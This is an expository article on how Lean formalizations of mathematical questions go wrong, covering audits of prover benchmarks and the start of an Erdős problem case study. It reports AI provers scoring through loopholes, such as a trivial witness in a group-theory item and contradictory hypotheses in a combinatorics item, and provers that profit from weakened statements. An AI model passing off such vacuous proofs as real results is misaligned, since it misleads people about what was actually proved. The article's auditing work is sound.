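# Misformalized statements and vacuous machine proofs of informally posed conjectures

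## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, where people or AI systems have written both the statement and the proof in a formal language. If the program accepts a proof, the proof almost certainly establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the question somebody wanted answered. A mathematician poses a conjecture in ordinary prose (the informal question), and a person or an AI system translates it into the formal language. A mistake in translation can make the formal statement easier than the conjecture, vacuous, or false. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal question, and misformalized otherwise.

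For decades people translated mathematics into formal languages by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. This is an example of autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. Other AI systems, called provers, search for proofs that the machine will accept, including proofs of open conjectures. Nobody reads all 13 million lines of such a proof, or needs to, as long as the machine checks it and somebody has read the statement.

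### Statement, proof and kernel

The proof assistant most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, starts from about the smallest one possible:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement, `2 = 2`, is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. Here, in the proof's place, is `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, Lean's name for the fact that a thing equals itself, gives a real proof. The statement stays the same, and people can write, read and argue about it before any proof exists.

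People rarely write proofs in the detail a machine needs. Instead, they call tactics, small programs that fill in missing steps and assemble a complete proof. Lean passes the result to its kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects it. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and checks that it matches the statement. It does this however the object was produced, so although a buggy tactic or an unreliable AI system may produce a bad proof, the kernel will reject it. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs.

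An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal when each implies the other, the second makes related objects equal once a user has grouped them into classes, and the third picks an element from any collection that has one. Users can declare more, but the *Axioms* chapter of the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine the foundations of proofs. The placeholder `sorry` uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which Lean can derive anything. The command `#print axioms` makes this easy to detect by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those behind earlier theorems that its proof cites. A finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond the standard three.

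The words in a formal statement get their meaning from definitions, most of which come from Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems in it. The kernel checks that a definition is well formed, but only the library's reviewers could judge whether the definition named `Perfect` matches what topologists mean by a perfect set. Questions near the edge of research often need notions that Mathlib lacks, so the person who formalizes the question has to define them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depended on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The statement's meaning depends on every definition in those lines that it uses.

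When a formal statement doesn't match the original question, the cause is usually that someone wrote the wrong statement, and rarely a limit of the formal language. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate the usual set theory of mathematics into the kind of type theory that Lean uses and, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, back again.

### From the question to the reported result

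In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) split the path from a question to an announced success into five steps. A textbook exercise they use as an example can be followed through all five.

1. **Informal question.** Show that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is one whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group, and a normal subgroup is one by which the group can be divided to give a smaller group. The prime 13 works. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 on division by 13, so there is exactly one, and a Sylow subgroup without rivals is normal.
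2. **Formal statement.** Somebody writes in Lean that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some natural number p. The words "prime" and "dividing 312" have dropped out.
3. **Prover.** An AI system receives the formal statement and looks for a proof. It can choose p = 1. The only Sylow 1-subgroup contains the identity element and nothing else, and that subgroup is normal in every group.
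4. **Kernel.** The kernel checks the proof with p = 1 and accepts it. This is correct.
5. **Reported result.** The score goes up by one, and a reader of the score concludes that the AI system can do this exercise in group theory.

The kernel's guarantee covers only step 4. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

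An informal statement can also be wrong before it is formalized. ProverBench, a collection of test problems for provers, contains the claim that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x gives u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source had swapped x and u, and a literal formalization would reproduce the mistake.

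### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In the same post, Xena has a two-line Lean definition with the theorem's name on the first line and this on the second:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. This is false, although it looks right and compiles, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, begin at 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Excluding only that case would not be enough, because a = 0 and b = c = 1 is also a counterexample. Requiring a and b to be positive fixes the statement.

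Compilation shows only that a formal statement is meaningful, with numbers where numbers belong, so a false statement can also compile. A proof of a false statement cannot, so a proof that the kernel accepts is evidence that the formalization did not make the statement false. However, many projects also let a prover disprove a conjecture. If a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem failed to require positive integers, such a prover could "refute" the theorem in one line by setting x, y and z to zero, and the kernel would accept the refutation.

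Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot this error. That seems fair for two lines of code, but it is less reassuring when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

### Default values

Lean's default values are harder to keep in mind than the convention that ℕ contains 0. A Lean function must return something for every input of its type, so Lean and Mathlib assign a value, usually 0, where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Thus 2/0 = 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and an infinite sum that diverges is 0. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0 because there is no −1 to return.

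Each of these can change a question.

If a real number x satisfies 1/x = x, then x must be 1 or −1. A direct Lean translation of this statement is false, because 1/0 = 0 in Lean, so x = 0 is also a solution. The formal statement is true only with the added condition that x is not 0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a school problem as an example of how subtraction can go wrong. The task is to find the whole number t from 1 to 6 for which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The formal version uses natural numbers, where a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. There 4 − 24 is 0, so the correct answer fails because the expression equals 180 at t = 2, as it does for every other t in the range.

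Divergent sums are worse, because the default can make a false claim provable. The sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without bound, so the claim that it is less than 5 is false. But Lean gives the sum the default value 0, so a prover asked to prove this claim would succeed at once.

Whether a formal statement is true can depend on the type of its numbers as well as its formula. Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page of older documentation, gives 5 − 10 as 0 in the natural numbers and −5 in the integers. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 4/3 is 1, which surprised a beginner in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's online discussions. One exercise asks for the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5 in ordinary arithmetic. Over the natural numbers, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so a formal statement with the answer 5 is false.

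The defaults are useful mostly because they make proofs shorter. Buzzard's usual example, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), is the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds in Lean without any condition on c because both sides are 0 when c is 0. Sébastien Gouëzel adds the formula for a change of variables in an integral. Users can apply it without first showing that the function has an integral, because if it doesn't, both sides have the same default value. The obvious alternative, a division operation that requires a proof that the denominator is invertible, soon becomes a burden. To show this, a participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) invites doubters to try writing 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) that way. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, considers a logic with a third truth value for undefined formulas and rejects it, partly because mathematicians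 would have to give up classical logic.

Lean is still consistent despite this. Its division is a function that agrees with ordinary division whenever the divisor is not 0, and the theorems proved about that function are true of it. But whoever writes a statement has to add the missing conditions by hand. For example, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

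### The kinds of misformalized statement

A statement is weakened if it is meaningful but easier to prove than the intended statement. It is vacuous if it is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold, or because some trivial object satisfies its conclusion. It can also be false or about something else. The examples below come from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, except for the consequence in the last row, which follows from a quantifier error on their list.

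| Kind | Example | Can a prover profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | An Olympiad problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality; the formal statement keeps only the inequality | Yes, part of the work is gone |
| Vacuous, contradictory hypotheses | "No number below N is a period of this word", where the numbers include 0 | Yes, any conclusion follows |
| Vacuous, trivial witness | The group with 312 elements and p = 1 | Yes, the trivial object is the proof |
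| False | 997 points have at least 1,991 midpoints between them, but the points may all coincide | Only if a refutation counts as success |
| About something else | "One δ for every ε" instead of "for every ε some δ" turns continuity at a point into being constant near it | Sometimes, if the new question is easier |

The usual checks miss contradictory hypotheses, from which any conclusion follows. A user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022) demonstrates this with a theorem that has the hypothesis 1 = 2 and the conclusion 3 = 4. Lean accepts the proof, and `#print axioms` reports no axioms. The command does list `sorry` when the user instead states 1 = 2 as a separate theorem, with `sorry` for a proof, and then uses it.

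The example with the word and its period arose this way. The problem concerns an infinite word in two letters that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. To express "minimal", the formalization required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. Since 0 is also smaller than N, the hypotheses imply that 0 both is and is not a period. An AI model derived this contradiction in a few lines and "proved" the theorem without addressing the combinatorics. Restricting the condition to numbers strictly between 0 and N fixes the statement.

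Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with the omissions that typically make a problem easier. That is right only for conditions on an object the prover has to find, like the prime p. Dropping a condition on what is given makes the claim stronger, because it must then hold in more cases, and often makes it false and so impossible to prove. For example, without the condition that the 997 points are distinct, they can all coincide and produce a single midpoint. The benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited contain both kinds of omission.

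### A wrong statement, a faulty checker and a mismatched paper

When somebody reports that a Lean proof "turned out to be wrong", it helps to ask what went wrong.

If the statement is misformalized, the proof is still valid and the kernel checked it correctly. Running the proof through a second checker will not fix the problem, so someone has to read the statement and correct it.

A fault in the checker is a separate problem, in which the kernel accepts a proof of something that does not follow. This was possible in Lean before a repair in July 2026, documented in the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A second checker helps with this kind of fault. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the Lean community runs several independent checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others.

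In some papers, the prose and the Lean code establish different things. OpenAI published several hundred mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results among them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Even if the file states that corollary faithfully and the kernel checks its proof correctly, this does not certify the proof of the conjecture. Even where the paper and the code state the same theorem, the written argument can contain an error that the formal proof avoids, since the kernel checks only the Lean file.

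A tool called comparator guards against some of these confusions. A trusted person writes the formal statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, so the prover cannot substitute a different one. According to the Lean Language Reference, users must still trust, among other things, that the person who wrote the file stated the problem correctly.

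## Audits of benchmarks: how often formal statements are wrong

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems that researchers use to score provers. Most benchmarks print an informal question next to each formal statement, which has let several groups systematically compare the two. Their results are the best available evidence on how often formalization goes wrong, but they mostly cover textbook exercises and competition problems, which have known answers and use standard vocabulary.

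### Five benchmarks and 4,833 findings

The widest audit is by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who wrote programs that search Lean statements for typical faults and ran them on five benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several variants because other groups copied, corrected or moved them to a newer version of Lean. The audit covered 13 variants, and the table totals the results for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Content | Problems | Variants | Statements checked | Findings | With a certificate |
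|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School and Olympiad competitions | 488 | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | Undergraduate textbook exercises | 371 | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| FormalMath | Olympiad to undergraduate level | 5,560 | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| CombiBench | Combinatorics | 100 | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| ProverBench | Mostly textbook examples and tutorials | 325 | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
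| Total | | 6,844 | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most findings are only warnings. One program looks for divisions a/b and issues a warning if it can't prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0. Others make similar checks for subtraction in the natural numbers and for functions such as the square root and the logarithm. A warning may therefore mean only that the program couldn't find a proof. Of 55 ProverBench warnings checked by hand, 42 correctly identified a missing necessary condition. The other 13 were false alarms, typically because the condition was somewhere the program didn't check, such as in the type of a variable. Even a missing condition can be harmless, since some formulas remain true under Lean's default values.

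The 398 findings with a certificate are more serious, because Lean can verify what the program found. The program looks for counterexamples by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and for vacuous theorems by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. But half of the 398 findings are axioms in ProverBench, 199 in all, which a prover could cite as if they were proven theorems. These axioms are a fault in the benchmark, but they don't show that any statement is misformalized.

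A single statement can trigger several warnings, and the audit counts forks (modified copies of a benchmark) separately, so its 4,833 findings across 10,318 statements do not mean that 47% of the statements are wrong. The five benchmarks contain 6,844 problems, so 3,474 of the statements checked are repeats. Two of the seven miniF2F variants contain identical formalizations, divided differently into training and test problems, and each adds the same 74 findings to the total. The smaller FormalMath variant is a selection from the larger one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also warn against reading the counts as error rates. The counts are a little rough as well, since the paper gives both 370 and 427 findings for ProverBench.

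The programs also miss many faults. In the exercise about a group with 312 elements, the formalizer forgot to require a prime, but the statement has no division or subtraction for the programs to flag. The certified counterexamples and contradictions therefore give a lower bound on certain kinds of fault, but no estimate of how many statements omit half the question or use the wrong concept. To find those, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the informal question. The paper also tests AI models as judges for this comparison.

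### Where the faults enter

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by the stage at which they arise and the repair they need. Their three main groups are fidelity (the translation is wrong), evaluation (the scoring accepts proofs it should reject) and maintenance (the benchmark becomes outdated, or its source was already wrong).

| Group | Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Missing content | A problem has two parts and the formal statement has one | Add what is missing |
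| Fidelity | Wrong translation | Numbers increase from a₁ to aₙ and then return to a₁; the formal statement makes the whole list increase, including the return | Correct the logic |
| Fidelity | Wrong type or concept | A definite integral stands in for an antiderivative, and its constant C becomes a free variable | Choose the right notion |
| Fidelity | Lean's conventions | Subtraction in the natural numbers stops at 0 | Add a condition or change the type |
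| Evaluation | Unsound acceptance | Lean's `apply?` bug let unfinished proofs pass | Check proofs more strictly |
| Maintenance | Drift or a bad source | Papers report miniF2F scores without naming the variant | Record versions, correct the source |

Any category of fidelity fault can make a problem easier, harder or impossible, so the category alone isn't enough to determine how a fault affects a score. Two FormalMath items show that a small slip can have a large effect.

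The first concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so M lies inside N, as the problem claims. In Lean's natural numbers, however, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. N then lies inside M, and the claim is false because 2 is in M but not in N.

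In the second item, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive n, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The formal statement imposes the condition for every natural number n, including 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note only that n can be 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the condition requires the empty sum, 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuous.

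### Three faulty items

An exercise in ProofNet, taken from Axler's linear algebra textbook, starts with a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U whose only vector in common with the null space of T is zero, and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the result can fail without it.

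The audit is wrong about this item. Lean accepts the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, whatever the dimension. If U is a complement of the null space of T, then U meets the null space only in zero, and every vector of V is the sum of a vector in U and a vector that T sends to zero, so T maps U onto the whole range. The formal statement is therefore true, and slightly more general than the exercise. Someone who wants a literal match with the textbook may object to it, but a proof of it also proves the exercise, which is not the case for most items on the audit's list.

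**Minimality in CombiBench.** In the problem about an infinite word with minimal period N, the hypotheses contradict each other, as the previous section explained, because this condition also covers N' = 0:

```
∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'
```

An AI model used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem. If the maintainers had judged the item by whether a prover could solve it, they would have concluded that it was correct. They have since fixed it.

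The source of one ProverBench item swaps x and u = y − 2x in its formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The swapped formula fails for the solution x = 0, y = 1. Here u = 1, so the left side of the formula is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3, since those powers are 1, about 3.7, and larger numbers.

Swapping the variables back would still leave the formal statement false. The Lean version omits the condition u = y − 2x and uses "for every n" where it should use "for some n". Even the corrected informal formula, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, gives only solutions in which neither u nor x is negative, so it misses solutions such as x = 0, y = −1. The item therefore has at least four faults, two in the source and two in the translation.

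### A line-by-line review of miniF2F

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) manually compared the informal and formal versions of all 488 miniF2F problems. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and rewrote over 300 of the Lean statements.

Some of the errors were in the informal text, which could lack a hypothesis, give a wrong answer, or omit an answer that the formal statement contained. The reviewers also found errors in about 40% of the formal statements, which they divided into three main groups:

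- 88 statements were simplified, for example by an extra hypothesis that helps the prover.
- 81 were "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal had changed substantially.
- 16 were unprovable, 13 of them in the test set and 3 in the validation set.

If the groups don't overlap, 185 of the 488 statements (38%) had errors, and all but 16 of the errors made the problem easier.

In one simplified item, the informal problem is to find x when the infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9. The answer is 72. The original formal statement requires proving only that 9 = √(x + 9), which is a useful step but omits the answer.

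The unprovable statements come from small slips, such as a missing pair of parentheses or an unsuitable function. The most instructive one states that if r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true for the cube root taught in school. But Mathlib defines powers of negative real numbers by way of complex numbers, and for negative r it makes r^(1/3) a positive number, half the cube root of |r|. The hypothesis therefore also holds for r = −(3 + √5)³, for which r³ + 1/r³ is negative and so can't be 5778. A reader who doesn't know Mathlib's definition would see nothing wrong with the formula.

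Ospanov and colleagues released two repaired versions of the benchmark. In the "simplified" version, the formal and informal statements match, and both contain the answer. In the "competition" version, both statements match the original competition problem, so the prover often has to find the answer before proving it.

Requiring the prover to find the answer creates a new difficulty. One competition problem asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. In the repaired version, the prover supplies a set and shows that a pair satisfies the equation exactly when it belongs to the set. The formal statement allows the prover to define the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation", which makes the proof trivial, so someone still has to read the set and decide whether it counts as an answer.

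### Errors move scores both ways

To measure the effect of the repairs, Ospanov and colleagues ran five provers on the old and new statements, with 32 attempts per problem. These are the results on the 244 test problems:

| Prover | Original | Repaired, simplified | Repaired, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
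| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every overall score fell after the repair. On the 45 test problems that had been excessively simplified, Goedel-V2 went from 42 solved to 36, and Goedel-Prover-SFT from 33 to 13. On the 13 test problems that had been unprovable, however, all five provers rose from 0 to between 4 and 8. Before the repair, no prover could have solved more than 231 of the 244 test problems, or 94.7%.

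It would be wrong to attribute the whole change to the removal of simplifications. Goedel-V2 lost about 19 problems overall on the simplified version, but its losses and gains in the three groups nearly cancel, for a net loss of 2. The reviewers also edited statements outside these groups, and provers do not solve exactly the same problems on each run.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested a complete pipeline, in which an autoformalizer from the Kimina project translated the informal problem and a prover tried to prove the result. With Goedel-V2 as the prover, the pipeline solved 77.5% of the original test problems when every accepted proof counted, but 49.2% when graders gave no credit for formal statements that excessively simplified the competition problem. On the repaired "simplified" version of the test set, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Both runs used the same AI systems, so much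 of the gap on the original came from the benchmark.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 20 problems whose formal statements had certified faults that made them unprovable. Neither of the two provers they tested solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. This shows that faulty statements can hide a prover's ability, but scores could only rise or stay the same because the researchers had selected only unprovable statements. The sample is also small, and most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these provers.

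Some errors in ProofNet appear to have had the opposite effect, raising provers' scores. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found formalization mistakes in 118 of the benchmark's 371 entries (31.8%) and released a corrected version called ProofNet#. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues restored the weakened statements to their ProofNet# form, the provers they tested scored lower.

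A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on scores partly cancel. Anyone comparing provers can't apply a single correction to all of them, because provers that are good at finding shortcuts gain more from weakened statements. Repairing miniF2F lowered Goedel-Prover-SFT's score by 9.8 percentage points but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's by only 5.3.

### Twenty-two statements that a prover refuted

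Better provers have made another kind of audit possible, because a prover that can also attempt refutations will expose false statements while trying to solve the benchmark. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent directs several others that search for Lean proofs. When one of these agents flags a statement as possibly false, the system tries to prove its negation or construct a counterexample. It reports the statement as false only if Lean accepts the refutation against the unchanged problem file.

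Maestro refuted 22 targets in five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Targets | Refuted | One of the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 672 | 2 | "f 1/2" means f(1)/2 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench (Olympiad level) | 60 | 1 | A moving point may sit where two circles coincide |
| arXivLean, June 2026 (recent papers) | 48 | 2 | A power of a matrix acts on each entry separately |
| FATE-X (advanced algebra) | 100 | 6 | "Not a field" replaces "not a division ring", which admits the quaternions |
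| NTP4VC (software verification) | 600 | 11 | Missing parentheses in an inserted expression |

The first PutnamBench case involves both a notation error and a default value. The problem concerns a power series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. The task is to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The formalizer wrote the conclusion as `Irrational (f 1/2)`. In Lean, function application takes precedence over division, so this means that f(1)/2 is irrational.

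The value f(1) is the sum of the coefficients. If only finitely many of them were 1, f(2/3) would be a finite sum of powers of 2/3. Setting that sum equal to 3/2 and clearing denominators would make an even number equal to a power of 3, which is impossible. So infinitely many coefficients are 1, the sum diverges, and Lean assigns it the default value 0. Then f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational, so the formal statement is false for every series the problem describes. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes the statement.

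The other PutnamBench case concerns five points on the unit circle. The sum of their pairwise distances is greatest exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The formalizer described a regular pentagon as five points that one can visit in a closed tour of equal steps. An equilateral triangle with two of its corners counted twice also fits this description, but its sum is not the greatest, so the equivalence fails.

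Going by Li and colleagues' descriptions, 16 of the 22 refuted targets contain translation errors, and the other 6 are faithful versions of false claims. Two of those 6 come from programs made deliberately wrong to demonstrate how a tool finds counterexamples. Another comes from a research paper on hypergraphs, which generalize networks by letting an edge join more than two points. The paper claims that certain hypergraphs contain k edges that together touch few points, but it never requires the hypergraph to have k edges. The Fano plane, a well-known hypergraph with seven points, satisfies all the hypotheses for k = 8 but has only seven edges. The maintainers of arXivLean removed both refuted targets.

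On PutnamBench this method gives a nearly complete count of false statements. With Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, Maestro proved 669 of the 672 targets and refuted 2, so at most 3 are false. The count does not include weakened or vacuous statements. These have proofs, so any that exist are almost certainly among the 669.

### The error rate depends on the reader

Published error rates for the same benchmark can differ widely. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether human-written formal statements match their informal questions. The experts found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F and 38.5% of ProofNet. Ospanov and colleagues put the rate for miniF2F at about 40%, and Poiroux and colleagues put the rate for ProofNet at 31.8%.

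Part of the difference may come from the variants that each group read, but the standard for counting errors also matters. Someone who checks whether the prover faced the full difficulty of the problem will count more errors than someone who checks whether the mathematical content is the same. For example, one of the statements that Ospanov and colleagues call simplified comes from a 1990 competition problem, which is to find the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The original formal statement adds three hypotheses that the denominators are not 0. The competition did not state these, and they save the prover some work. But a mathematician reading an equation with fractions takes them for granted, so one could equally well call the original formal statement faithful.

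Second readings tend to find more errors. In *Fyan*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) rechecked 300 statements that Chen and colleagues' experts had labelled, half as consistent with the informal question and half as inconsistent. They changed 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels (37%) to "inconsistent" and none the other way. Some of these changes may reflect a different standard rather than an oversight, because Zhao and colleagues were testing their own tool, which applies a strict criterion.

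*SemantEq* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. It reviewed labels in ProofNetVerif, a set of formal statements that people had marked as faithful or not, and changed 102 of them from "equivalent" to "non-equivalent". It reviewed only pairs labeled "equivalent", so labels could change in only one direction, and it compared each statement with a reference formalization instead of the informal question.

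Repaired benchmarks can still contain errors. In one repaired multiple-choice problem that Ospanov and colleagues print, the informal options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, while the options in Lean are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The correct answer, 2, appears in both lists, so the formal statement is provable and a successful proof would not reveal the mismatch. Ospanov and colleagues write that they have a formal proof of every repaired statement, but the programs of Ammanamanchi and colleagues report three counterexamples in each of the two repaired versions. A statement with a proof cannot have a counterexample, so unless the two groups used different files, at least one report is wrong about those items.

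These benchmarks are mostly older, and some of their authors may have had little experience with Lean. The most careful recent collection is by Buzzard's group at Imperial College London. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main results of 50 Annals papers. They mostly chose results that could already be stated using Mathlib's definitions, reviewed every statement by hand, and wrote to the papers' authors when the meaning was unclear. When they then had AI models search for errors, the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations.

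For another 7 papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption. Most of these omissions are trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a quantity by a multiple of the logarithm of ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem must assume that ℓ is at least 2. Formalizers have to write down such conditions, which specialists supply without noticing. Browning and colleagues corrected all the problems before releasing the collection, and in early October 2026 they reported that nobody had found another misformalized statement since.

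They also report that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems stated in Lean, had 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalized ones. These figures don't give an error rate either, since one correction can cover several statements and one statement can need several corrections. Open problems lack the safeguard of a standard solution. If a prover solves a well-known textbook exercise in an unexpectedly easy way, anyone can compare its proof with the standard one.

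## Erdős problems settled in a version nobody intended

Many of the open problems that people give to provers come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website called Erdős Problems. By 17 October 2026 the site listed 1,221 problems, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which counts 576 as resolved and 318 solutions written in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. A formalizer who starts from the website is therefore translating Bloom's interpretation of what Erdős wrote.

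Many of the Lean versions are in Formal Conjectures, a public repository that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. In their 2026 paper *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues count 7,559 statements in the repository. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are supporting material such as small tests of definitions.

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but misformalized statements still get through. Firsching and colleagues report 291 that contributors have since fixed. (Browning and colleagues' figure of 511 corrections may have a later date or a different way of counting.) They sort the errors by origin:

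- **Translation:** the informal question was clear and the formalizer got it wrong.
- **Underspecified:** the informal question was right but left something unsaid.
- **Source:** the informal question was not what its author intended.

Two kinds of translation error make up 83% of the fixed cases. That may overstate their share of all errors, because a Lean expert can fix a bad translation without knowing the field, while a flaw in the source is harder to recognize. Problem 124 had both a translation error and a flaw in the source, and people who knew only Lean could have found only the translation error.

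### Problem 124

Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list their powers: 1, 3, 9, 27, … and 1, 4, 16, 64, … and 1, 7, 49, 343, …. Is every sufficiently large integer a sum of numbers from these lists, if each entry may be used at most once? The number 1 is in all three lists, so a sum may include it up to three times. Problem 124 is the same question for any whole-number bases 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ that satisfy

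1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Erdős published the problem in two versions. In 1996 he, Burr, Graham and Li asked a harder question that allows only the powers dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹ and so on, for a fixed k of at least 1, so the number 1 is no longer available. The bases must then have no common factor, because powers of 3, 6 and 9, for example, would add up only to multiples of 3. In 1997 Erdős repeated the problem in two collections without the restriction to higher powers or the condition on common factors. Both the website and Formal Conjectures had this later version.

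In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Harmonic's prover, Aristotle. Within hours Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, announced on X that Aristotle had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years, and named the 1996 paper as the source.

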